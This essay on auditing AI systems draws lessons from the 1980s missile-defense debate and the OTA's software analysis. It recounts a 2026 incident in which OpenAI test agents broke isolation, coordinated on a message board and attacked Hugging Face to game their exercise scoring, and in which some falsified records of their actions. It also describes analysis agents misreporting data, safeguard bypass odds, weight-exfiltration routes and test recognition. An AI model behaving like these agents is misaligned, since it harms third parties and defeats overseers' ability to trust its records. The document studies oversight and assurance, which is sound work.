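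Confidentiality is another obstacle, because the evidence that would convince an outsider is often what the company most wants to protect. Zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical technique for proving a statement about data without revealing the data, may eventually help. For now they require too much computation to be practical on a large scale.

Finally, a company can change a system minutes after the auditor finishes. Continuous monitoring would solve this if auditors could trust the monitoring equipment and the company could be sure that the equipment leaked no other information. Auditors could also work permanently inside the company, as US government inspectors do at nuclear power plants.

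Brundage and colleagues added that auditors would eventually have to deal with deception by AI models as well as by people. They thought models were at least a few months away from sophisticated scheming to undermine an audit. Six months after they published, a group of AI agents tried to falsify records of their own actions, and outside investigators had to work from those records.

### The METR and Redwood investigation

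In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in breaking into software. It ran tens of thousands of AI agents, models that use tools to carry out long tasks, and intended to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 began communicating on an improvised message board, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. Four days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

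OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems, to examine what the agents had done. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. They published their report on August 26, the same day OpenAI published its own.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out the terms. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between June 26 and July 13, and nearly all the material the team reviewed dated from July 7 or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions:

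1. Which models took part, and were they in use inside the company or only under test?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the nature of ExploitGym contribute to the misbehavior?

OpenAI requested the last of the seven questions. The other six resembled questions that METR had proposed shortly before in a general plan for investigating such incidents. But METR's plan also covered whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior. The agreement left these out, along with the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR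 urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had acknowledged that a full inquiry could take weeks or months and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

The team took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The team could describe the general terms of the arrangement, but OpenAI could remove any other unpublished information from the report.

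### Six days on the premises

The original plan was two days of work at OpenAI's offices at the end of July. The team started with about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and raw reasoning. It asked for more and received about 200, plus the full contents of the message board late on the last day. The team warned in its draft that it could not draw confident conclusions, and OpenAI invited the investigators back for two days in early August.

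By then the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much of the attack these covered, the team drew 100 messages at random from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could trace only three of those to an agent in its transcripts. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained about 30 percent of the relevant activity.

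OpenAI then invited the team back for a third visit and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had. This time the set covered every agent from the test whose transcript mentioned the message board during the main period. Wijk and colleagues repeated their sampling and concluded that they now had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. In total they had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

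The sampling partly addressed the completeness problem that Brundage and colleagues describe. If the team had stopped after the first visit, it could have accurately described an unrepresentative group of agents. However, the sampling could reveal gaps only in the transcripts of agents that used this board. Agents also communicated elsewhere, and OpenAI supplied the copy of the board. Wijk and colleagues thought that the other channels carried a small minority of the messages and that nobody had significantly altered the copy, but they could not be sure.

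From the raw reasoning, Wijk and colleagues found that the attacking agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to the exercises. The agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. Press accounts had commonly described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 mentioned information about the scorer or access to it in their reasoning. Many also had other motives, and the investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully. A search of the transcripts found three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none did so.

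OpenAI's own report contained much less of this evidence. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* noted that the report had essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models, and Forlini noted that it omitted the instructions given to the agents. The outside team did not print the full instructions either, but it established that the instructions clearly restricted the agents to one intended method of attack.

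### Limits and objections

About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as a research prototype not intended for release. The investigators could not query the model, which OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it removed the main advantage that AI evaluators normally have over OTA. The investigators could not rerun the test with different instructions to see whether the agents would behave better. Like OTA's analysts, they had to rely on documents, data and interviews. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

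The investigators also had far more text than three people could read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. The investigators gave most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, and checked what they could by hand. The remaining 5 percent or so of the agents in the incident were based on the same model.

Wijk and colleagues called this arrangement a serious limitation. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The analysis agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and one summarized a plainly malicious act without making clear that the act was deceptive. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies but were not confident they would have detected any.

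The transcripts were also imperfect evidence, because agents had falsified entries in about 7 percent of them. All the examples the team found were small, obvious experiments, but more skillful falsification would have been harder to notice.

The investigation's analysis agents were unreliable, but Wijk and colleagues thought the work would have been impossible in the time available without them. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, therefore goes further than the evidence in calling the investigation a failed test of the idea that people can use AI to counter dangerous AI. The investigation does give a good reason to use models from more than one developer in future, since a model unrelated to the models under investigation would be less likely to share their biases.

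Other critics objected to OpenAI's terms. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, reported that they asked why the team had only six days on site, why the company excluded the agents' earlier activity and the aftermath of the attack, why the investigators could not use the main model, and why OpenAI had failed to preserve about 10 percent of the activity logs. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way.

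In OpenAI's favor, the company twice extended the visit and supplied most of the additional data the team requested. It also answered questions during its own investigation. Wijk and colleagues called the exercise an excellent precedent. Within its agreed scope, the report is good evidence of what the agents did and the reasons they gave. It cannot support a conclusion about whether OpenAI's systems are safe, and it does not offer one. The team's investigation was closest to assurance level AAL-1 in its length and its dependence on the company, although the scale is for audits of companies and only loosely fits an investigation of a single incident.

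The investigators also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this had influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stood by their substantive conclusions. Kahn argued for a regulator that could compel companies to hand over evidence. This would reduce the pressure on investigators because their access would no longer depend on an invitation. OTA's board had a similar power because it could issue subpoenas.

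## Judging claims by physics and countermeasures

Carter had access to the laboratories' secret plans, but no working weapon existed for him to examine. To judge the plans, he first defined the goal a defense would have to meet, then used physics and geometry to work out what a device would have to do to meet it. Next, he looked for countermeasures, or ways an opponent could defeat the defense. Finally, he compared what those countermeasures would cost the Soviet Union with what the United States would have to spend to overcome them.

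### Fixing the goal

Carter argued that nobody could say whether a defense "works" without stating its purpose, which supporters and skeptics of SDI both often failed to do. A successful defense might be a shield that let nothing through, or a modest system that protected missile silos and cost less to build than to overcome. The administration had been inconsistent about the purpose. Four days after Reagan's speech, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger said he wanted a defense that was "thoroughly reliable and total." The Defense Department later said that the purpose was to deter war, and that saving lives during a war was a different goal.

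Carter started with the most ambitious goal, a near-perfect defense, which he defined as one that let through no more than about 100 megatons of nuclear explosive, roughly 1 percent of the Soviet arsenal. (A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT.) He admitted that this threshold was very generous. Just 5 megatons, exploded over the ten largest American cities, could kill several million people and wound more than 10 million others. The generous threshold made a negative verdict stronger, because a defense that failed to meet it would also fail to meet a stricter one.

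### A laser in orbit

For his first example Carter chose the space-based chemical laser, which people had discussed more than any other weapon for striking missiles during boost. Hydrogen and fluorine react inside the laser and give off infrared light, and a large mirror focuses the light on a missile until it burns through the skin. Carter imagined satellites that each carried a 20-megawatt laser and a mirror 10 meters wide. He then calculated how many the United States would need if the Soviet Union launched all of its 1,400 missiles at once:

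1. Even a perfect laser beam spreads. The smallest possible angle, in radians, is about 1.2 times the wavelength of the light divided by the width of the mirror. With a wavelength of 2.7 micrometers, the angle is 0.32 millionths of a radian, and the beam makes a spot 1.3 meters wide at a distance of 4,000 kilometers.
2. Twenty megawatts spread over that spot deliver 1.5 kilowatts to each square centimeter. Carter estimated that a solid-fuel missile, built with a little care, could absorb about 10 kilojoules per square centimeter. The laser would therefore have to hold its beam on the missile for 6.6 seconds. At 2,000 kilometers the spot has a quarter of the area, so 1.7 seconds would be enough.
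3. A missile like the MX burns for 180 seconds. The defense would lose the first 30 while it confirmed the warning and the missile climbed to where the beam could reach it. In the remaining 150 seconds, at 1.7 seconds each, one laser could destroy about 90 missiles. About 15 lasers would have to be within range.
4. Satellites in low orbit cannot stay above one country. To keep the Soviet missile fields covered, the United States would need satellites at 32 positions around the Earth, of which only about three would be close enough at any moment. For each laser in range it would have to keep almost 11 in orbit, or about 160 in total.

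Carter called the ratio in the last step the absentee ratio. It made every Soviet improvement expensive for the United States, because the defense would have to add lasers all around the world to gain one over the Soviet Union. He repeated the calculation with different assumptions:

| Change from the original case | Lasers needed in orbit |
|---|---|
| None | 160 |
| The Soviet Union doubles its missiles to 2,800 | 320 |
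| It puts all 1,400 missiles in one region | 500 |
| It shields the missiles and spins them in flight, so that each withstands six times as much energy | 960 |
| It uses fast-burning engines | 800–1,600 |
| Its missiles burn as slowly as the existing SS-18 | 90 |
| The United States makes each laser 100 times brighter | 20–30 |

The last two rows favor the defense, and Carter found no fundamental reason why engineers could not build a laser this bright. But it would need a power of 80 megawatts and a mirror effectively 50 meters wide, and it would be about 10 million times brighter than the laser in the Air Force's airborne test laboratory. By a very rough estimate, a defense able to destroy 1,000 missiles would also need 10 million kilograms of chemical fuel in orbit, or about 670 space shuttle loads.

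Carter warned readers not to rely on the precise numbers. His estimate of how much heat a future missile could withstand was probably right only to within a factor of two or three. For existing Soviet missiles, the uncertainty was closer to a factor of ten. The calculation was more reliable for showing which quantities mattered and how the number of satellites would grow when one of them changed.

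Carter also used physics to set limits on the X-ray laser, whose design was secret. A one-megaton bomb releases about 4 billion megajoules, of which at most a few percent could end up in the laser's beam. Mirrors like those of the other lasers cannot direct X-rays into a beam, so designers would have to shape the laser material into long, thin rods. Even then, the beam would spread by at least 20 millionths of a radian. Carter used these figures to calculate the performance of a perfect X-ray laser without revealing anything about the one at Livermore. He thought that even with perfect devices, the United States would need roughly one in orbit for every Soviet missile.

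### The cheapest reply

Fast-burning engines were the countermeasure that most weakened the proposals. Carter cited studies done for the Defense Department, which found that a missile about the size of the MX could finish burning in less than a minute, at an altitude of 80 to 90 kilometers, if it carried 25 percent less payload. The chemical lasers would then have only 20 to 40 seconds to work. X-rays and particle beams could not reach the missile, because the atmosphere would absorb or disrupt them.

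These countermeasures would have drawbacks for the Soviet Union. At 90 kilometers the air is still too dense for a missile to release warheads very accurately or to put out light decoys, so the missile would need another 10 to 15 seconds of careful maneuvering higher up. Small missiles with one warhead each would also cost two to three times as much per warhead as the MX.

To compare what each side would have to spend, Carter supposed that the Soviet Union built 1,000 such small missiles in one region for $10 billion to $20 billion. The United States would then have to add 270 laser satellites. Nobody knew what a laser satellite would cost, but to avoid outspending the Soviet Union, the United States would have to build, launch and maintain each one for no more than about $37 million to $74 million. Some of the Soviet missiles could also be cheaper decoys, with working engines but no warheads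 or precise guidance.

The Soviet Union could also attack the satellites, whose orbits are predictable. It would need to destroy only enough of them to open a hole in the defense above its missile fields. Carter thought any directed-energy weapon good enough to destroy missiles would be even better at destroying satellites, so progress in the technology would help both sides.

SDIO later accepted the cost test in principle by adopting the Nitze criteria, named after Paul Nitze. These required a defense to be militarily effective, able to survive an attack, and easier for the United States to maintain than for an opponent to counter. SDIO and its critics therefore agreed on a standard, though they expected different results.

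### Ten silos and ten cities

The same defensive equipment can be good enough for one purpose and hopeless for another. Carter showed this with an example in which interceptors never miss.

Suppose the Soviet Union has ten warheads and aims one at each of ten American silos. If the United States wants to save a single silo so that it can still retaliate, it needs only one interceptor. The defenders pick a silo at random once the attack is under way, so Soviet planners cannot know in advance which silo to attack more heavily.

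Now suppose the targets are ten cities, and the United States wants to save them all. The Soviet Union can aim all ten warheads at any one city. An interceptor on the ground protects only the area around it, so each city needs ten of its own, for a total of 100. Ninety will go unused, but nobody can know beforehand which ones. If the Soviet Union adds ten more warheads, the city defense needs another 100 interceptors, while the silo defense needs only one more.

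The example applies to ground-based defenses near their targets. A weapon that destroys missiles during boost protects every city at once, which is one reason SDI's supporters cared so much about that phase. But a near-perfect defense, even one that uses boost-phase weapons, also has to prepare for every method the attacker might try. The attacker can concentrate on getting a few warheads through, for instance by hardening only 1 percent of its missiles.

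### The best case for a limited defense

By 1987 SDIO was proposing a first phase that would stop only some of the attacking warheads. OTA estimated that it might destroy from a few to a modest fraction of them. SDIO replied that the fraction mattered less than which warheads the defense stopped. OTA's 1988 report includes a worked example of this argument, using a strategy called adaptive preferential defense.

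In the example, 2,000 warheads attack 1,000 targets. Half of the targets face one warhead each, and the other half face three each. The defense has 1,000 perfect interceptors.

If the defense chooses which warheads to intercept at random, each warhead has a 50 percent chance of getting through. Half of the targets facing one warhead, or 250, survive. A target facing three warheads survives only if the defense stops all three, which has a 12.5 percent chance (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). About 62 of these targets survive, for a total of about 312.

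The better tactic is to start with the targets that are easiest to save. The defense uses 500 interceptors to protect the 500 targets that face only one warhead each. The remaining 500 interceptors are enough to protect 166 of the other targets, at three interceptors each. The same 1,000 interceptors now save 666 targets, up from 312.

Soviet planners could try to prevent this by aiming the same number of warheads at every target. But SDIO planned for orbiting interceptors to destroy some missiles first. These losses would be random, so some targets would have fewer warheads approaching than others. Computers on the ground would then work out where the surviving warheads were going and choose which targets to defend.

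SDIO's analysts concluded that the tactic could protect a useful fraction of selected targets against the attack they expected in the mid-1990s. OTA explained why it might work and what its limits were. It suited silos, command posts and other isolated targets, where saving some has value even if the rest are lost. It would not save a city, because a city can be hit at many points, and blast and fires from one explosion spread to the areas around it. Maneuverable Soviet warheads would also make it hard to predict which target each was approaching.

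Decoys were a greater danger. Carter had imagined a Soviet force in which nine light decoys accompanied each warhead. If the sensors in OTA's example could not tell them apart, the defense would need ten interceptors to protect a target from a single warhead, and its 1,000 interceptors would save only 100 targets. The tactic could double the interceptors' value, but failing to recognize decoys could reduce it by a much larger factor.

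OTA also gave reasons to doubt that the strategic benefit was worth having. SDIO said that uncertainty about an attack's result would deter Soviet leaders. OTA noted that many people thought the threat of retaliation already deterred them, and that there might be cheaper ways to complicate an attack, such as making American missiles more mobile.

### Technical judgment and the Fletcher study

Before giving his verdict on near-perfect defense, Carter described four mistakes that he thought were common among people without technical training:

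- They equated a working device with a working defense. In the early 1960s engineers showed that one missile could intercept another, but 20 years later defenses that used this method were still relatively inefficient.
- They compared missile defense with the atomic bomb or the Moon landings. Weinberger had recalled that eminent experts once dismissed the bomb and the long-range missile. Carter's answer was that nature sets fixed obstacles, while an opponent looks for new ones and can use several at once.
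- They expected a breakthrough to remove the difficulties. A breakthrough could just as easily help the attacker, and the X-ray laser might prove to be an example.
- They had too much confidence in predictions of how a complex system would perform. British and German air defenses in the Second World War could learn from one raid to the next, but a defense against nuclear missiles would get no such practice.

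Carter said that no one could prove future technology would fail to provide a near-perfect defense, so the question was one of technical judgment. He judged the prospect too distant to guide government policy or public expectations. Besides the cost of protecting cities, he relied on three facts: someone had already identified a countermeasure to every proposed defense, the Soviet Union could redirect its weapons at cities if it feared losing the power to retaliate, and a missile defense would not stop bombers, cruise missiles or a bomb hidden on a ship. He did not reach a similar verdict on limited defenses, because their value depended on disputed ideas about what deters a nuclear war.

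SDI's supporters could point to a much larger official study. After Reagan's speech, the administration asked more than 50 scientists and engineers, led by former NASA head James Fletcher, to identify promising technologies and plan a research program. The Department of Defense published an unclassified summary in *The Strategic Defense Initiative* in April 1984, the same month as Carter's paper. The summary called the technological challenges "great but not insurmountable."

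The Fletcher team had a panel to study countermeasures. The team's members argued that each countermeasure had a drawback for the attacker. A hardened missile, for example, carries less or flies less far. They thought an opponent could defeat any one kind of sensor but would find it very hard to defeat several working together. They also stressed the advantage of destroying missiles during boost. Each future missile might release tens of warheads and hundreds of decoys, so destroying it before then could spare the later defenses 100 targets or more.

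Carter partly answered the last argument. With an absentee ratio of about ten, the United States would have to buy ten satellites to have one in the right place, which would cancel the benefit of destroying ten warheads at once but not the benefit of removing hundreds of decoys. The size of the advantage therefore depended on how many good decoys the Soviet Union could build and whether its missiles burned slowly enough for the defense to reach them.

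The two sides disagreed more sharply about layers. The Fletcher team favored several defenses in sequence, and calculated that three layers that each missed 10 percent of the warheads would together miss only 0.1 percent. Carter considered this multiplication misleading because the layers affect one another. Suppose 10,000 warheads approach, and the second layer has enough interceptors for 2,500 of them and misses 15 percent of those it shoots at. If the first layer lets through 2,500, the second lets through 375. If the first lets through 5,000, the second has no interceptors for half of them, and 2,875 get through. The second layer's failure rate rises from 15 percent to more than 57 percent, although its equipment works as before.

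On other points the Fletcher team was cautious. It said that several critical problems would probably take 10 to 20 years of research, that protecting the satellites was potentially a serious problem, and that nobody could make an informed decision to develop a system until the end of the decade. These statements are compatible with Carter's, because a research program can be worth paying for even if its most ambitious goal is remote. But the summary ended by suggesting that scientists might indeed make missiles "impotent and obsolete," Reagan's phrase, although the team had not shown that a defense could keep up with an opponent free to add missiles. Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon official responsible for research, had told the *New York Times* in May 1983 that no defense would work if the number of Soviet missiles could grow without limit.

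Many members of the team worked for contractors or weapons laboratories that could expect to carry out the research. That is a reason to treat the team's optimism with caution, but it does not explain the whole disagreement. Carter wrote that experts mostly accepted the same facts and calculations about countermeasures. They disagreed about whether an apparently fatal flaw, found so early, should end work on an idea or researchers should continue in the hope of a solution. They also disagreed about whether Soviet leaders would stake their security on an untried countermeasure. Some thought a defense would be worthwhile even if the Soviet Union could defeat it, provided it pushed Soviet planners toward smaller, single-warhead missiles, which would be less tempting to fire first or to target in a first strike.

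### Physicists and programmers

Carter's laser calculation was persuasive partly because other people could check it. *Arguments that Count* (Slayton, 2013), a history of American debates over missile defense, compares the arguments of physicists with those of computer scientists. Slayton uses the term "disciplinary repertoires" for the codified knowledge and mathematical rules that experts use to make sense of a new problem. In the 1950s the government's leading science advisers recognized that missile defense would need very fast computers, but they had no way to analyze the risks of relying on those computers. They instead analyzed radars and missiles, which they could assess with physics. Advisers could speak with authority about the danger that complex software would fail catastrophically only decades later, once computing had become an established science.

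During the SDI debate, physicists and computer experts still argued differently. According to *Disciplining Technopolitics*, an essay on that debate, physicists analyzed idealized systems and drew on the objectivity of their discipline, while computer experts described complicated, faulty systems and appealed to common sense. A physicist could show that a beam must spread by a certain angle. Programmers knew from experience that large programs always contain errors, but they had no accepted formula for converting that experience into the probability that a particular program would fail in its first battle.

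The physicists had an advantage in the debate, but they had not necessarily found the greatest risk. OTA's 1988 finding on software was at least as damaging to SDI as any calculation about lasers. Physics did not settle the argument either. In a review of Slayton's book, Cimbala (2014) notes that physicists and computer experts were each divided over missile defense. The physicists Edward Teller and Richard Garwin disagreed about SDI.

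Some of the programmers' difficulty came from the nature of software. *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses*, from the Federation of American Scientists, cites the software engineer Fred Brooks's distinction between the complexity of nature, which scientists presume is governed by universal laws, and the "arbitrary complexity" of software, which has to fit institutions and requirements that people have created and keep changing. An analyst cannot derive software's behavior from a few general principles.

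### What could take the place of physics for AI

A trained AI model is more like Brooks's software than like a laser. Its developer chooses the training method and most of the data, but the model's abilities come from billions of numerical adjustments that nobody plans individually. Carter's method still helps an assessor in some ways.

His first step transfers easily to AI. If a company says that its safeguards are robust, an assessor can ask which attackers they are supposed to stop, what harm they should prevent and how many failures would be acceptable. A filter that blocks 99 percent of requests to write spam is useful, much as a missile defense that lets some warheads through can still be useful for protecting silos. The same filter might be inadequate against requests for help with a biological weapon, where one failure could be disastrous, as it could be in defending a city.

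Attackers also have this advantage against AI safeguards. If a safeguard has a 99 percent chance of stopping each attempt to misuse a model, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers may do better because they learn from their failures.

Developers respond by combining refusal training with filters on requests and answers. The Fletcher team's multiplication works here only if the safeguards fail independently. In that case, three safeguards that each miss 10 percent of attacks would together miss one in a thousand. But an attacker who disguises a request in a code may get past all three with the same trick. In the worst case, all three miss the same attacks, and the combined system still misses 10 percent.

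AI developers who run a model on their own computers have one advantage that a missile defense would have lacked. They can study attacks, close an attacker's account and repair a filter the next day. They lose this advantage when they publish the model's weights, because an attacker can then work in private on a copy that the developer cannot change.

In a few cases an assessor can calculate a limit much as Carter did. Suppose a model's weights fill a terabyte and the only connection out of the data center carries a megabyte per second. Even a skilled thief would need almost 12 days to send them out. The assessor then looks for easy countermeasures. The thief might compress the file, find a second connection or carry the weights out on a portable drive. The company can use the calculation to identify the routes it has to close.

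Nobody can make a comparable calculation of what an AI model can do, because no accepted theory sets an upper limit on the abilities that training can produce. Computer scientists can show, usually by relying on unproved assumptions, that some mathematical tasks would take any machine too long, but these results don't cover tasks like persuading an employee to reveal a password.

Researchers have instead found regular trends. As developers add computing power and data, a model's average error in predicting text tends to fall along a smooth curve. METR tracks a more practical measure, the length of the tasks that models can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need to do them. An assessor can use such trends as a warning that a dangerous ability may be close. But the trends summarize past results, and a new training method can change them. They also describe averages or chosen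 sets of tasks, so they can't establish an upper limit for a particular ability. Forecasters have often misjudged how fast AI would improve.

Another approach is to argue that a model is too weak to cause a certain harm. An evaluator breaks the harm into steps and tests whether the model can complete them with good tools and instructions. If it cannot manage even the easiest necessary step, the argument is fairly strong. A narrow failure is much weaker evidence, because better prompting, further training or a new tool might change the result. Carter's conclusion about near-perfect defense could hold even if his estimate of a missile's hardness were off by a factor of two or three. An AI assessor needs a similar margin but has no theory for calculating how large it should be. The argument also stops working as models improve. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody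 could argue that leading models were unable to attack a real company's computers.

Once a model can cause harm, the case for its safety has to rest largely on safeguards, which evaluators can test directly. If testers make 300 independent attempts to get past the safeguards and none succeeds, they can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of such attempts would work. But this holds only for attempts like those the testers made. Criminals will look for methods that the testers missed, just as Soviet engineers would have looked for weaknesses that SDIO had not considered.

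## Judging systems that cannot be tested under real conditions

A missile defense system's computers would have to track hundreds of thousands of objects and choose thousands of targets, with little or no human help once a battle began. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment judged that there was a significant probability, "large enough to take seriously," that the software would cause a catastrophic failure in the system's first use in a real war.

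OTA defined a catastrophic failure as a fall in performance to 10 percent or less of the expected level. A defense designed to destroy 10,000 warheads would fail catastrophically if it stopped only 1,000 of them. OTA acknowledged that the 10 percent line was arbitrary. David Parnas, one of the critics on its advisory panel, preferred to define catastrophic failure as the United States relying on the system for its defense and then discovering a major flaw.

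### The argument about software

OTA began with a point that both supporters and critics of SDI accepted, that large programs always contain errors. Engineers who worked on AT&T's telephone switches told Congress that, despite rigorous tests, their software had about one error per thousand lines when it first entered the network. An error can have no effect for years until a particular combination of inputs triggers it.

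Testing cannot find all of these errors because a program can face too many situations to check them all. OTA cited an estimate by the computer scientist John Shore that checking every addition an eight-digit calculator can perform, at one per second, would take about 1.3 billion years. Testers therefore try a small selection of realistic scenarios. For Safeguard, an earlier American missile defense system, they fired one or two missiles at a time toward a test site in the Pacific.

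Extra safeguards can introduce errors. The space shuttle had four computers running identical software and a fifth running a different program as a backup. Shortly before one early launch, a fault in this backup arrangement kept the fifth computer from synchronizing with the other four, and NASA had to wait a day.

People trust some large programs anyway, mostly because they have used them for a long time. Telephone engineers correct errors as they appear, and if a new switch works badly, they can put the old one back. OTA compared SDI with the telephone network and with Safeguard on several traits that dependable systems tend to share:

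| Trait | Telephone network | Safeguard | SDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of hard use | Yes | No | No |
| Surroundings that engineers can predict | Yes | No | No |
| Failures that do little harm | Yes | No | No |
| Requirements that rarely change | Yes | Yes | No |
| Similar earlier systems to build on | Yes | Yes | No |

Engineers could not learn to trust SDI's software by using it in battle, because it would probably be used only once. They could not fix an error until the war was over, and, as Carter had pointed out, defenders in a nuclear war would have no earlier raids to learn from.

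Soviet engineers would also try to defeat the system with decoys and tactics that its programmers had not expected. Each new Soviet weapon would force the Americans to change the software, and the changes would bring new errors. In a large program that people keep altering, repairs eventually add errors faster than they remove them, and the Soviet Union would partly control how often the software had to change. OTA thought the software might never pass even its more realistic peacetime tests.

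Simulated battles were the obvious substitute for real ones. Engineers normally check a simulator by comparing its predictions with what happens. Nobody could do this for a mass launch of missiles amid nuclear explosions, or for the countermeasures that Soviet commanders would choose. OTA concluded that repeated failures in simulation would show the software was not dependable. Success would give some confidence, but nobody could measure how much.

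For the same reason, OTA put no number on the probability of failure. It judged that the risk was serious and that nobody could calculate it. Some newspapers reported that SDI was likely to fail. OTA's director, John Gibbons, and SDIO's director, Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, replied in a joint letter to the *Washington Post* that a significant probability was not the same as a likelihood. Kim Holmes (1988) then wrote in the Heritage Foundation's *Myth and Reality* that the chances of failure were remote, which OTA had not said either.

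### Replies from SDIO and the Heritage Foundation

SDIO called its software problems manageable and pointed to Minuteman and Aegis as weapons that had entered service without full system tests. OTA conceded part of the argument, noting that both superpowers relied for deterrence on nuclear forces that neither had ever used in a full attack.

Minuteman and Aegis are weaker precedents for missile defense than they first appear. The Air Force could launch Minuteman missiles one at a time from a test range, and engineers can learn a good deal about a mass launch from single flights because each missile's flight depends little on the others. A missile defense depends on sensors, computers and weapons working together, so they can learn less about the whole by testing its parts. Aegis is a closer match, but a ship's crew can practice against target drones and return to port if the software fails.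 OTA thought that Aegis had not had to meet demands as stringent as those on a missile defense, and that its success was still not fully established.

Fred Brooks, the software engineer, told a Senate hearing that he saw no reason why engineers could not build SDI's software with existing methods. Even if he was right, this would not have settled the matter for Congress, because engineers might build a program that would work in a war without being able to show that beforehand.

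SDIO relied heavily on simulation to close this gap. By June 1987 it had committed about $276 million to battle management research. OTA counted about $78 million of this for simulations and the technology behind them, but only $2.5 million for new methods of writing dependable software and $3.1 million for hardware and software that keep working after a fault.

*Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989), written by a defense consultant for the Heritage Foundation, gave the fullest reply a year after OTA's report. It argued that critics had imagined one enormous program in a central computer, and that SDI could instead use many small computers, each with its own software, so that if one failed the rest would keep working. Experts advising SDIO had recommended a decentralized design in 1985. They estimated that even without coordination, the defense would need only about 20 percent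 more weapons to make up for those that fired at the same target.

Decentralizing would have made the programs smaller and easier to test. It would also have limited the damage from losing any one computer, but it offered less protection against software errors. The Heritage Foundation's main example was a plan for thousands of small interceptors in orbit, which would presumably have all carried the same program. If so, a decoy that fooled one interceptor could have fooled them all, because copies of a faulty program fail in exactly the same way under the same conditions, as OTA had already explained.

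The consultant also described a September 1986 SDIO experiment that tracked a rocket in space and destroyed it by collision. Programmers wrote the software, about a million lines, in six months, and it worked perfectly the first time. This is good evidence that a large program can succeed on first use. But the experiment's planners also chose the target, which the Soviet Union would have done in a war.

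The Heritage Foundation argued that simulation suits software especially well, because a program "cannot tell" whether its inputs come from a real attack or from a machine imitating one. This was true of the software of the time, and it answers part of OTA's objection. The program would respond to a simulated attack just as it would to an identical real one, but the simulation would include only the Soviet tactics that Americans had thought of.

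The Heritage Foundation accused SDI's critics of a double standard, since nobody asks for a full-scale nuclear war to prove that offensive missiles work. This is reasonable if, as SDIO argued, uncertainty alone would help deter an attack. OTA accepted that a president and Congress might decide to trust software on these grounds if it had passed every peacetime test. It added that the risk might seem acceptable for SDI's first phase, which would have had little effect on the strategic balance. But Heritage's argument does not support relying on the defense to save cities after deterrence has failed.

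### How many tests are enough

Statistics can show how far testing falls short. If a system fails in a fraction *p* of the situations it meets, its chance of getting through *n* independent tests without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When this chance is 5 percent or less, a tester who sees no failures can say with 95 percent confidence that the true failure rate is below *p*. For small *p*, this takes about 3/*p* tests.

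To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester therefore needs about 30,000 consecutive tests without a failure. After a single failure, the tester needs to run more tests or accept a weaker claim. The rule also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real conditions, that somebody would notice a failure, and that nobody changes the system during testing.

SDI could not have met even a modest standard of this kind. To be 95 percent confident that the chance of a catastrophic failure was below 10 percent, the United States would have needed 29 realistic full-scale battles without such a failure.

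Engineers have the same difficulty with software that must be extremely reliable. Ricky Butler and George Finelli studied programs on which lives depend, such as those that control aircraft, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A common goal for such programs is less than one failure in a billion hours. By the 3/*p* rule, one copy would have to run without failure for about 340,000 years to support a claim that it meets this goal. Butler and Finelli also rejected a popular shortcut, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the computer uses the majority's output. The reliability calculated for this method depends on the versions failing independently, and no practical amount of testing can establish that they do.

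In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed that if a program has run for a certain time without failing, and an assessor knows nothing else about it, there is only about an even chance that it will run that long again without failing. Other evidence, such as a careful development process or a good record for similar programs, can raise the odds, but they doubted that it could raise them enough to support claims of extreme reliability.

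Running 30,000 tests on an AI model may be feasible, since an evaluator can run many copies at once. Making the tests resemble real use is harder. The Heritage Foundation's assumption about software no longer holds, because an AI model can sometimes tell that its inputs come from a test.

Suppose a model recognizes 90 percent of its tests and behaves perfectly in all of those. After 30,000 tests without a failure, only the 3,000 that it did not recognize reveal anything about its behavior in use. They support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, which is ten times weaker than the evaluator thinks. To support the original claim, the evaluator needs 300,000 tests:

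| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed if the model recognizes none | Tests needed if it recognizes 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
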